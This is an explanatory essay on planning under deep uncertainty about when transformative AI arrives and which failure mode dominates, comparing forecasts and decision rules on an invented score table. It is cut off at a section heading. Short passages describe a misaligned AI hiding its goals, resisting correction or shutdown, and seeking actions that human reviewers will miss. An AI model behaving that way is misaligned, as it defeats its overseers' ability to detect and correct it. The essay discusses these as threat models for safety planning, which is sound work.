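# Robust planning under deep uncertainty about AI timelines and failure modes

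## What is deep uncertainty, and why do plans for advanced AI face it?

Robust planning means choosing a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of possible futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them. Water managers, transport agencies and climate researchers use it for decisions about reservoirs, roads and coastlines, which have to last for decades in conditions nobody can forecast. It is meant for cases of deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how to model the world, what probabilities to assign or how to value outcomes.

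Governments, AI companies and charitable funders are in that position with advanced AI. They have to commit money, laws and careers now, before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. They do not know when it will arrive or which failure mode (a distinct way in which a system, safeguard or plan can fail) to guard against most.

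### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known. Someone who bets on a single number in European roulette faces risk, because the chance of winning is 1 in 37 and no reasonable person disputes it.

Under ambiguity, people dispute the probabilities but little else. Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding find one forecast that gives a 20% chance of rain and another that gives 60%. They do not know which to trust, but they agree on what rain is, how it forms and how it would affect the wedding.

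Parents choosing a school for a five-year-old face something worse, called deep uncertainty. One parent expects the job market of the 2040s to reward technical training, while the other thinks machines will do that work and confidence with people will matter more. They cannot settle the matter by comparing odds because they have different pictures of how the economy works. They may also disagree about whether a good income is the purpose of schooling.

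Safety engineers use the word "risk" in another sense, for the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adopt that sense in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and explain why the probabilities are hard to estimate for AI. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Developers also build a modern AI system by fitting billions of numerical settings to data, rather than by assembling parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour.

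Trends in the inputs to AI development are only a limited guide to what models will be able to do. Training error falls fairly regularly as developers add computing power and data, but Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that particular abilities can appear suddenly and without warning. They add that by the time regulators properly understand what a system can do in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

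### How wide the timelines are

A timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and is best given as a spread of dates. Many published timelines are for a related event instead, most often the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, and they published the results in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports the survey's medians alongside those from other methods. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a personal estimate in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from spring 2026, next to one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's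 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a much later date from a panel of experts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), presented three separate forecasts from Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project.

| Date of estimate | Forecaster | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Grace survey, reported by Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | not given |
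| 2023 | Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | not given |
| Spring 2026 | Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI | 2050 | not given |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 to Apr 2030 |
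| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Jan 2030 | June 2027 to Oct 2070 |

A median alone doesn't show most of this uncertainty. In the spring, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for expert-level AI to arrive, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Forethought divides the same forecast by US presidential term, giving a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

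Much of the gap between the rows arises because they cover different events. An "automated coder" is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than a human worker, which is the survey's first question. Full automation of labour is a higher bar still, because employers must also put the machines to work. The survey's answers to these last two questions are 69 years apart, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

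Anyone comparing forecasts therefore has to check their definitions, which are sometimes missing. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, includes the prediction "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score it, since the report does not define the term. The expert panel did have a standard, which Lee describes as AI that surpasses top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

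Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. The last three rows are forecasts of the same event, made in the same month by colleagues who share a model and a body of evidence. Their medians are about two years apart, but the dates by which each forecaster is 90% confident the event will have happened range from 2030 to 2070. Across a much broader set of questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

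### What changed in autumn 2026

Timeline forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 around the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that nearly all groups had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

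The largest shift came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's contribution to the research was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

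Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose to use on its own over the world's best human research team working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

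How far to trust the revision depends largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of that material had several plausible readings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It would be a mistake either to dismiss the finding on those grounds or to delete the later dates from the table. The expert panel answered in the spring, before the report existed, so older information explains some, but probably not all, of the gap between the panel's date of 2050 and the forecasters' 2027.

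### Ways it could go wrong

Five failure modes recur in discussions of advanced AI.

- Misaligned AI escaping control: a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and acts to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down. The more capable the system, the better it can conceal this until people have lost the means to respond.
- Deliberate misuse: a person or group uses a capable system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The AI may be working exactly as its user wishes, so obedience is no protection.
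- Seizure of power by a small group: those who control the strongest systems use them to escape elections, courts and the need for other people's cooperation. In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes, even successful alignment leaves power by default with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.
- War or racing between states: governments afraid of falling behind cut safety work to go faster, or attack a rival before its lead becomes permanent. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning.
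- Gradual loss of human influence: companies, officials and voters hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people can no longer steer the whole. No single event marks the point of failure, which makes it hard to say when to step in.

Forecasts of harm do little to rank these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. An industrial accident or the first hours of a war could meet that threshold, so the forecasts give a planner little help in judging which kind of harm is more likely.

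### Why the date and the danger cannot be planned for separately

The odds of each failure are related to when advanced AI arrives, so planners cannot estimate the two separately and multiply them.

Ord's essay in Forethought compares advanced AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. In 2028 the president, the leading companies and the core technology would mostly be the same as today, and Ord would bet on a scenario in which one laboratory recklessly lets AI improve itself. By 2035 an investment bubble might have burst and eliminated today's leading companies. China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry in response to export controls, or might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Double-digit unemployment might have made it possible to pass laws that no parliament would pass now.

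The speed of progress is also likely to depend on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives early, the most likely reason is that AI has begun to automate its own development, so capability may climb steeply and leave little time for testing. Lifland and colleagues want a pause for this reason. They worry about misalignment and racing, and argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher built in 2027 and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Slower progress through the 2030s and 2040s would leave more time for safety research, but also more time for institutions to become dependent on AI, so gradual loss of human influence deserves more weight in that case. That last step is an inference from how this failure works, and no one has measured it.

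Planning for timelines and failure modes separately would miss how the main danger depends on when AI arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early and late arrival are equally likely. If AI comes early, misalignment is the main danger with probability 60% and gradual loss of influence with probability 10%; if it comes late, the probabilities are 20% and 50%. Averaged over both dates, they are 40% and 30%, which fits neither case. A planner who divided the budget according to these averages would do too little work on misalignment if AI came early and be badly prepared for gradual loss of influence if it came late.

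What people do also affects when advanced AI arrives. A race between states brings the date forward, and a war over chip factories could push it back. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody chooses to slow down, so the date depends partly on what their readers decide.

### Does "deep" add anything?

A critic can accept all of this and still reject the term. Uncertainty about dates, on this view, is just a wide probability distribution. Where experts disagree, give each a weight and average: with three experts the combined forecast for year *t* is

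*p*(*t*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*t*) + *w*₃*p*₃(*t*),

where the weights add up to one. Dependence between date and danger calls for a joint distribution over both, which is more work but no different in kind. Ord comes close to this position, suggesting that one could do a lot worse than mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines. The method has a real virtue: it stops a minister from picking whichever credible date is most convenient.

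The difficulty lies in choosing the weights and the models behind them. Cotra's reading of the METR report illustrates this well because each step is explicit. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If the total growth rate doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for all of the increase, and their rate of improvement must more than double. It would have to triple if compute and algorithms had previously contributed equally. Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

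Algorithms, in turn, come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a standard production function in which the two matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of labour. Finding improvements two to three times as fast therefore requires labour to be roughly four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

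If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, finding improvements 2.5 times as fast would take a 3.7-fold rise in labour; with an exponent of 0.3, it would take a 21-fold rise. These two alternative exponents are invented for illustration, but they show that the same measurement from Anthropic can imply very different things about how much AI is already helping and whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Experts who disagree on these points disagree about how research works, and their forecasts of the date follow from that.

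Averaging experts' estimates leaves the conflict in place and can conceal how much a decision depends on it. Suppose one expert puts the chance that AI arrives before a safety programme is finished at 70% and another puts it at 10%, and suppose the programme is worth funding only if that chance is below 50% (again, invented figures). The average crosses 50% when the first expert's weight passes two-thirds. The programme is therefore worth funding if that weight is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7, and nobody has the evidence to choose between the two. Weather forecasters can be weighted by their record on thousands of past forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to use in this way. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

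The models in the mixture may also all be wrong at once. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model assigned less than a 4% probability to progress being as fast in November as its authors now infer from METR's report. They have possible explanations but haven't firmly concluded where the model went wrong.

The critic is right that someone who decides alone and is willing to pick weights can always write down a single distribution, and that calling the uncertainty deep changes nothing if every reasonable choice of weights favours the same plan. These conditions seldom hold in planning for AI. Legislators, companies and funders have to act together while holding different models. They also disagree about how to value a faster cure for disease against a small added chance of catastrophe, which no forecast of dates can settle. A single distribution would give them one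 more thing to argue about, and several formal decision rules do not require them to agree on one first.

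## Which rules choose a plan when the probabilities are disputed?

A decision rule chooses a plan based on how each one scores in a set of scenarios (possible futures). Some rules also require a probability for each scenario.

The scores in the table below are invented for illustration and run from 0, a catastrophe, to 100, the best outcome anyone could reasonably hope for. In each scenario, AI arrives early or late, and the main danger is misalignment or misuse. An alignment sprint spends nearly all the money on technical research into making AI systems do what their developers intend. Institution building funds regulators, courts and treaties, which take years to become effective. The mixed programme does some of both. Strict limits cap how capable AI systems may become, so the result is tolerable in every scenario but never excellent.

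| Plan | Early misalignment | Early misuse | Late misalignment | Late misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment sprint | 60 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Institution building | 10 | 15 | 90 | 85 |
| Mixed programme | 40 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict limits | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

### Five rules

Write *v*(*x*, *s*) for the score of plan *x* in scenario *s*, and *p*(*s*) for the probability of that scenario. The expected value of a plan is the sum of its scores, each weighted by its probability:

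*E*(*x*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *v*(*x*, *s*).

The planner adopts the plan with the highest total. If nobody can supply probabilities, the planner can use the principle of insufficient reason, an old proposal to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Institution building then comes first with 50, ahead of the mixed programme (48.75), strict limits (45) and the alignment sprint (37.5).

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary, since a lack of evidence about the odds is not evidence that they are equal. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the future into scenarios. For example, an analyst might split early misuse into an engineered pathogen and an attack on the power grid, with every plan scoring the same in both as it did in the original scenario. With five equally likely scenarios, institution building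 drops to 43 and the mixed programme wins with 46, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the mid-twentieth century, picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad:

maxₓ minₛ *v*(*x*, *s*).

The worst scores are 20 for the sprint, 10 for institution building, 35 for the mixed programme and 45 for strict limits, so maximin picks strict limits.

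Minimax regret is a less gloomy relative, due to another statistician, Leonard Savage. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best available plan would have achieved there:

*r*(*x*, *s*) = max*ᵧ* *v*(*y*, *s*) − *v*(*x*, *s*),

where *y* ranges over all the plans on offer. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, minₓ maxₛ *r*(*x*, *s*). In the table, the best scores are 60, 45, 90 and 85, which gives these regrets:

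| Plan | Early misalignment | Early misuse | Late misalignment | Late misuse | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment sprint | 0 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| Institution building | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mixed programme | 20 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 0 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

The mixed programme wins with 30. It is not the best plan in any scenario, but it is never very far behind.

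Satisficing means seeking a plan that meets a set standard instead of the best possible score. With a standard *c*, one version of the rule counts successes:

*N*(*x*) = the number of scenarios in which *v*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *c*.

If the standard is 40, strict limits pass in all four scenarios, the mixed programme in three and the other plans in two each. If it is 50, strict limits pass in none and the other three plans pass in two each. Because the ranking depends on the standard, a group that uses satisficing to avoid arguing about probabilities may argue about where to set the standard instead.

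Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, starts from a best estimate *ũ* of some uncertain quantity *u* and asks how wrong the estimate could be before a plan failed to meet the standard. Around the estimate lies a family of nested sets *U*(*α*, *ũ*), which grow as the "horizon of uncertainty" *α* increases. The robustness of a plan is the largest horizon within which it always meets the standard:

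*α̂*(*x*, *c*) = max { *α* ≥ 0 : *v*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *c* for every *u* in *U*(*α*, *ũ*) }.

Under info-gap, the planner adopts the plan with the greatest robustness. This method requires an estimate and a measure of distance from it, and a list of four named scenarios has neither. The planner can apply info-gap to the example once the uncertain quantity is a number, such as the chance that AI arrives early.

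### What would the odds have to be?

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for cases where the range of outcomes is limited. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without a view on where in that range they fall. No plan in the table can be adopted without such a view, but planners can use the same approach to find which disagreements they have to settle.

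Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, and suppose misalignment and misuse are equally likely at either date. Each plan then has one average score for early arrival and another for late arrival.

| Plan | Average if early | Average if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment sprint | 40 | 35 | 35 + 5*p* |
| Institution building | 12.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 − 75*p* |
| Mixed programme | 37.5 | 60 | 60 − 22.5*p* |
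| Strict limits | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Institution building has the highest expected score when *p* is below about 52%, the mixed programme when it is between about 52% and 67%, and strict limits when it is higher. Institution building and the mixed programme score equally when 87.5 − 75*p* = 60 − 22.5*p*, which gives *p* = 27.5/52.5, or about 52%. The mixed programme and strict limits score equally when 60 − 22.5*p* = 45, which gives *p* = 15/22.5, or about 67%.

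Two funders who put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 45% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should back institution building. They would need to resolve it if their estimates were 45% and 60%. The sprint never wins under these assumptions, because it can win only if misalignment is the more likely danger. If early arrival were certain and *q* were the chance that the danger was misalignment, the sprint would score 20 + 40*q* and beat strict limits once *q* passed 62.5%.

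### Adding a scenario, then a plan

Suppose we add a fifth scenario, in which companies or states evade the limits by training models in secret or moving to a country that does not enforce them. The sprint scores 25 in this scenario, institution building 20, the mixed programme 30 and strict limits 5. The worst score for strict limits falls from 45 to 5, while the mixed programme's falls from 35 to 30, so maximin now picks the mixed programme.

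Maximin treats the new scenario the same whether its probability is one in three or one in a million. A 1% chance of evasion would lower the expected value of strict limits by only 0.4 points. Minimax regret still selects the mixed programme, because every plan does badly when limits are evaded and the largest regret in that scenario is only 25.

Minimax regret is vulnerable to a different kind of change, because adding a plan that nobody would choose can alter which plan wins. For example, a crash programme against early misuse could be added to the original four-scenario comparison, scoring 95 in early misuse and 0 in the other three scenarios. Its largest regret is 90, the worst of any plan, so a planner using this rule would not choose it. But it raises the best available score in early misuse from 45 to 95, which adds 50 to every other plan's regret in that scenario. The mixed programme's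 largest regret doubles to 60, institution building's rises to 80 and the sprint's to 75. Strict limits now win, with a largest regret of 50.

The crash programme shows how much better the planners could have done against early misuse, so a defender of minimax regret could say that it is relevant to the choice. But it is odd that adding it to the options should make the rule favour strict limits over the mixed programme when neither plan's results have changed in any scenario. A lobbyist for strict limits could also get them chosen by proposing another plan that no one would ever adopt.

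### Is robust satisficing a rule of its own?

Analysts who work on deep uncertainty often combine robustness with satisficing by asking that a plan meet its standard across a wide range of scenarios, or of probability distributions over scenarios. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this norm as it appears in Robust Decision Making, a RAND Corporation method that uses computer simulations to compare plans. They see its appeal, since a plan that is optimal on somebody's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. The harder of their two questions about the norm is whether it really avoids using probabilities.

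To say that one plan succeeds across a wider range of futures than another, one needs a way to measure the range. At a standard of 40, the mixed programme passes in three of the four scenarios, but three in four is also its probability of passing if all four are equally likely. Counting scenarios therefore relies again on the principle of insufficient reason, and the result depends on how someone has divided the futures into scenarios.

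Planners who count probability distributions instead of scenarios are still assigning probabilities if they treat each distribution as possibly correct and give it a weight. Savage pointed out that these probabilities of probabilities reduce to a single set of ordinary ones. For example, if 20% and 60% are equally credible values for the chance of early arrival, the chance is 40%.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid the collapse, which happens only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is poor, even a perfectly rational person would have no precise probabilities, and the whole set correctly describes that person's state of mind. On that view, a measure of how much of the set supports a plan is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many readers this will persuade, and note that writers on deep uncertainty often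 call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. Someone who counts scenarios cannot use this defence, because exactly one scenario will come true.

The problem does not arise for a plan that meets the standard in every scenario. At a standard of 40, strict limits succeed in all four scenarios, so it doesn't matter how anyone weights them. Robust satisficing is easiest to defend when such a plan exists. When planners have to trade one failure against another, they rely on implicit probabilities.

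Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why robustness should go with satisficing. One could equally choose the plan that is *best* under the largest share of probability distributions, as the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. They compare the choice of plan to an election in which each distribution has a vote. Starr's rule works like a plurality election, where each distribution votes only for the plan that does best under it, while robust satisficing lets each distribution approve every plan that meets the standard.

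Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting, as the invented example shows. If every value of *p* from 0% to 100% gets an equal vote, institution building wins with 52%, against 33% for strict limits and 14% for the mixed programme. But if we add a near-copy of institution building that averages 10 if AI comes early and 88.5 if it comes late, the near-copy takes 29% of the votes and leaves the original with 24%, so strict limits win. If each value of *p* instead approves every plan with an expected score of at least 50, institution building gets 50% approval and stays in first place with or without its near-copy. This is an advantage because anyone can divide a policy into slightly different versions.

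The advantage depends on a fixed standard, however. In Robust Decision Making, analysts usually define an acceptable result as one with low regret, so adding a plan can change which results are acceptable. Before the crash programme was added, the mixed programme had a regret of 30 or less in every scenario; afterwards it has a regret of 60 in early misuse. The economist Amartya Sen's condition α rules this out by requiring that a winning option still win when a losing option is removed. RAND's Robert Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against spoilers matters much more, especially where the danger is a global catastrophe. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that left the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, although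 regret would then be zero.

Even with a fixed standard, robust satisficing can fail to distinguish a plan from a worse one. A weaker version of strict limits that scored 41 in every scenario would pass a standard of 40 as often as the original, although the original is better in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition, so that planners first discard the plans that fail it and then choose among the rest on other grounds. They also concede that beating plurality voting is a modest achievement. Other voting methods may be better still, and many need no standard of acceptability.

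In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad has since suggested treating such methods as rules of thumb that suit institutions facing deep uncertainty, rather than as a definition of rational choice. Thorstad also notes that one person can decide what counts as good enough fairly easily, while a diverse group may struggle to agree on how much of each good is enough, or even on which goods to include.

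### Is info-gap theory maximin under another name?

The invented table helps to illustrate this dispute, which has lasted for years. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of early arrival is 40%, with the two failure modes equally likely, and the planners think it could be off by up to 20 percentage points. The worst case for both institution building and the mixed programme is a 60% chance of early arrival, where their expected scores are 42.5 and 46.5 respectively. Strict limits score 45 and the sprint does worse. Maximin over this range therefore picks the mixed programme.

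Now suppose the law requires an expected score of at least 50. No plan guarantees this across the whole range. Institution building meets the requirement until the chance of early arrival passes 50%, so it tolerates an error of 10 points in the estimated chance. The mixed programme meets it only up to about 44%, an error of 4 points, and the other two plans never meet it. Under info-gap theory, the best plan is institution building because it tolerates the largest error.

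Ben-Haim (2010) uses crossing curves of this kind to argue that maximin and info-gap are different rules. To use maximin, planners have to say how bad things could get. Planners who have no idea how wrong the estimate is can still use info-gap, provided they can say how good a result they need.

The mathematician Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, replies that this comparison fixes the horizon of uncertainty for maximin but leaves it free for info-gap. Maximin has no such restriction. Let the planner choose a plan *x* and a horizon *α* together, and define the payoff as

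*g*(*x*, *α*, *u*) = *α* if *v*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *c*, and −∞ otherwise.

The worst *u* within the chosen horizon then determines the outcome. The planner wants *α* to be as large as possible but must avoid the infinite penalty, so the solution is the plan that meets the standard over the largest horizon, which is also the info-gap choice. Sniedovich compares the opposing argument to searching the centre of Melbourne to prove that Australia has no kangaroos.

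Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim accepts that maximin can always describe an info-gap decision after the fact, given a suitable assumption about how bad the planner thinks things might get. But Ben-Haim argues that real planners cannot adjust that belief to make the answer acceptable. This fairly describes how the two methods differ in use, though it does not make info-gap a new theory of choice.

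For AI planning, a more important objection is that info-gap is local. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich argues that because the method works outwards from an estimate, it cannot handle severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be badly wrong. If the true chance of early arrival were 80%, institution building would have an expected score of 27.5, and its 10 points of robustness around 40% would not cover the error. Ben-Haim answers that the nested sets usually expand without limit and that nobody has to believe the estimate. But the method still ranks a plan by the distance from the estimate to the plan's nearest failure, so outcomes further away don't affect the ranking. Ben-Haim also acknowledges that changing the estimate usually changes the decision.

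Some theorems connect robustness to the probability of success under particular conditions. The connection holds in this example because the mixed programme reaches 50 only at values of *p* where institution building does too. When the plans are not related in this way, a claim that the more robust plan is more likely to succeed needs an argument that the truth probably lies near the estimate. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, complain that users of info-gap theory bring in plausibility this way, ad hoc and against the theory's own premise.

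### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by degrees of belief, think it is a mistake to look for a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy is to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Sunstein quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who followed Savage in rejecting the distinction between risk and uncertainty because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

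Part of the mathematical support for the reply comes from Wald, the inventor of maximin. He proved that, under broad conditions, a plan has the highest expected value for some set of probabilities if no alternative or mixture of alternatives beats it in every scenario. In the table, strict limits are best only if the chance of early arrival is above 60%, however one divides that chance between misalignment and misuse. A planner who adopts strict limits because of maximin is therefore acting as if the chance were above 60%. A Bayesian would want the planner to state and defend that belief.

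The problem is clearer when the crash programme is added to the options. If the failure modes are equally likely, minimax regret switches from a plan that makes sense when the chance of early arrival is between 52% and 67% to one that makes sense only when it is above 67%. Yet early arrival has become no more likely. The switch has no good justification if minimax regret is meant as an account of rational choice for one person.

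Sunstein replies to Friedman that people's choices can imply probabilities without showing that they have good grounds for them. An economist could infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly argues that a political scientist could no doubt produce a number for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would want to act on that number.

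This does not refute Broome's advice, which is for when the grounds are poor and a decision is due anyway. That advice is hard to improve on for a single official who is free to choose. In a legislature, break-even odds are often more useful than either a single forecast or a rule with hidden probabilities, because the members only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below 52% or 67%.

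### Who decides which worst cases count?

Break-even odds still depend on the list of scenarios, and maximin depends on it completely. Sunstein discusses the philosopher John Rawls's defence of maximin, which applies when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face nearly unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threats must be "realistic".

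That addition undermines the claim that the rule works without probabilities. As Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it at least a rough probability. Someone has to decide whether threats such as secret training runs or an extraterrestrial attack are credible, and under maximin this decision can determine which plan is chosen.

The condition about gains is also hard to satisfy for AI. Sunstein observes that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth, and warns that regulators should consider possible "miracles" as well as disasters. A society that spent heavily to remove every catastrophic hazard whose probability it didn't know might have nothing left for the very bad ones it knew to be 90% likely. Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what is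 lost by avoiding it. In the table, strict limits raise the worst score from the mixed programme's 35 to 45, but lower the score in each late scenario by 15 points. That trade is well worth making if a score below 40 means that civilisation does not recover, but probably not if 35 means only a bad decade.

Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. When the chance of real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if they later prove excessive.

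AI alignment researchers have their own tradition of assuming the worst, for various reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several of these reasons, and each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

Worst-case assumptions are most justified when planning against an opponent. If a misaligned AI is searching for an action that ten human reviewers will miss, what matters is whether it can find one, even if such actions are rare. The training process, by contrast, isn't optimized to produce a dangerous AI, so if half of the systems it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Answering the objection that a dangerous result is far-fetched therefore requires an argument about how common dangerous systems are among those that training might produce. Shlegeris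 admits to having confused these two cases until shortly before writing the post.

There are also reasons to plan for a bad scenario that seems unlikely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A researcher may also concentrate on bad scenarios because effort does more good there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *P*, follows a logistic curve, so that an extra unit of progress raises that chance roughly in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*). This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, a 25-fold difference. If so, someone who thinks disaster unlikely should prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and a pessimist should prepare for better ones. There may also be a hundred unlikely ways to fail, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training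 data, and blocking many of them can be worthwhile because success requires avoiding them all.

In a suggestion reported in the post, Mary Phuong reduces the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the possibility that they will. The difference matters because maximin can rule out a national plan on the basis of a single scenario. A researcher may focus on a scenario because effort does the most good there, but that alone does not justify rejecting a plan over it. The case for giving the evasion scenario this much weight is stronger, because companies and states that want to escape the limits will look for weaknesses in them. Planners should therefore list it even if every particular method of evasion seems improbable.

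The people who draw up the list of scenarios usually have interests in the outcome. A company that would lose money under strict limits has a reason to propose the evasion scenario, and a supporter of limits has a reason to call it fanciful. Neither motive shows whether the scenario is plausible. It would help if planners let opponents of each plan nominate scenarios, required an explanation of how each one could happen, and published which additions change the choice of plan. Planners would still have to judge those explanations, because no decision rule can determine which scenarios are plausible.

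Scenarios that nobody has imagined will also be left out. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that a plan that does acceptably in every imagined scenario is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unimagined ones, but they are not sure they would endorse it. The table gives a reason for caution, since strict limits were the only plan to score at least 40 in all four original scenarios but did worst in the fifth. Computer searches can examine many more combinations of assumptions than a committee could write down, but people still have to choose which assumptions to vary and how far.

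## How can a plan be tested against thousands of futures?

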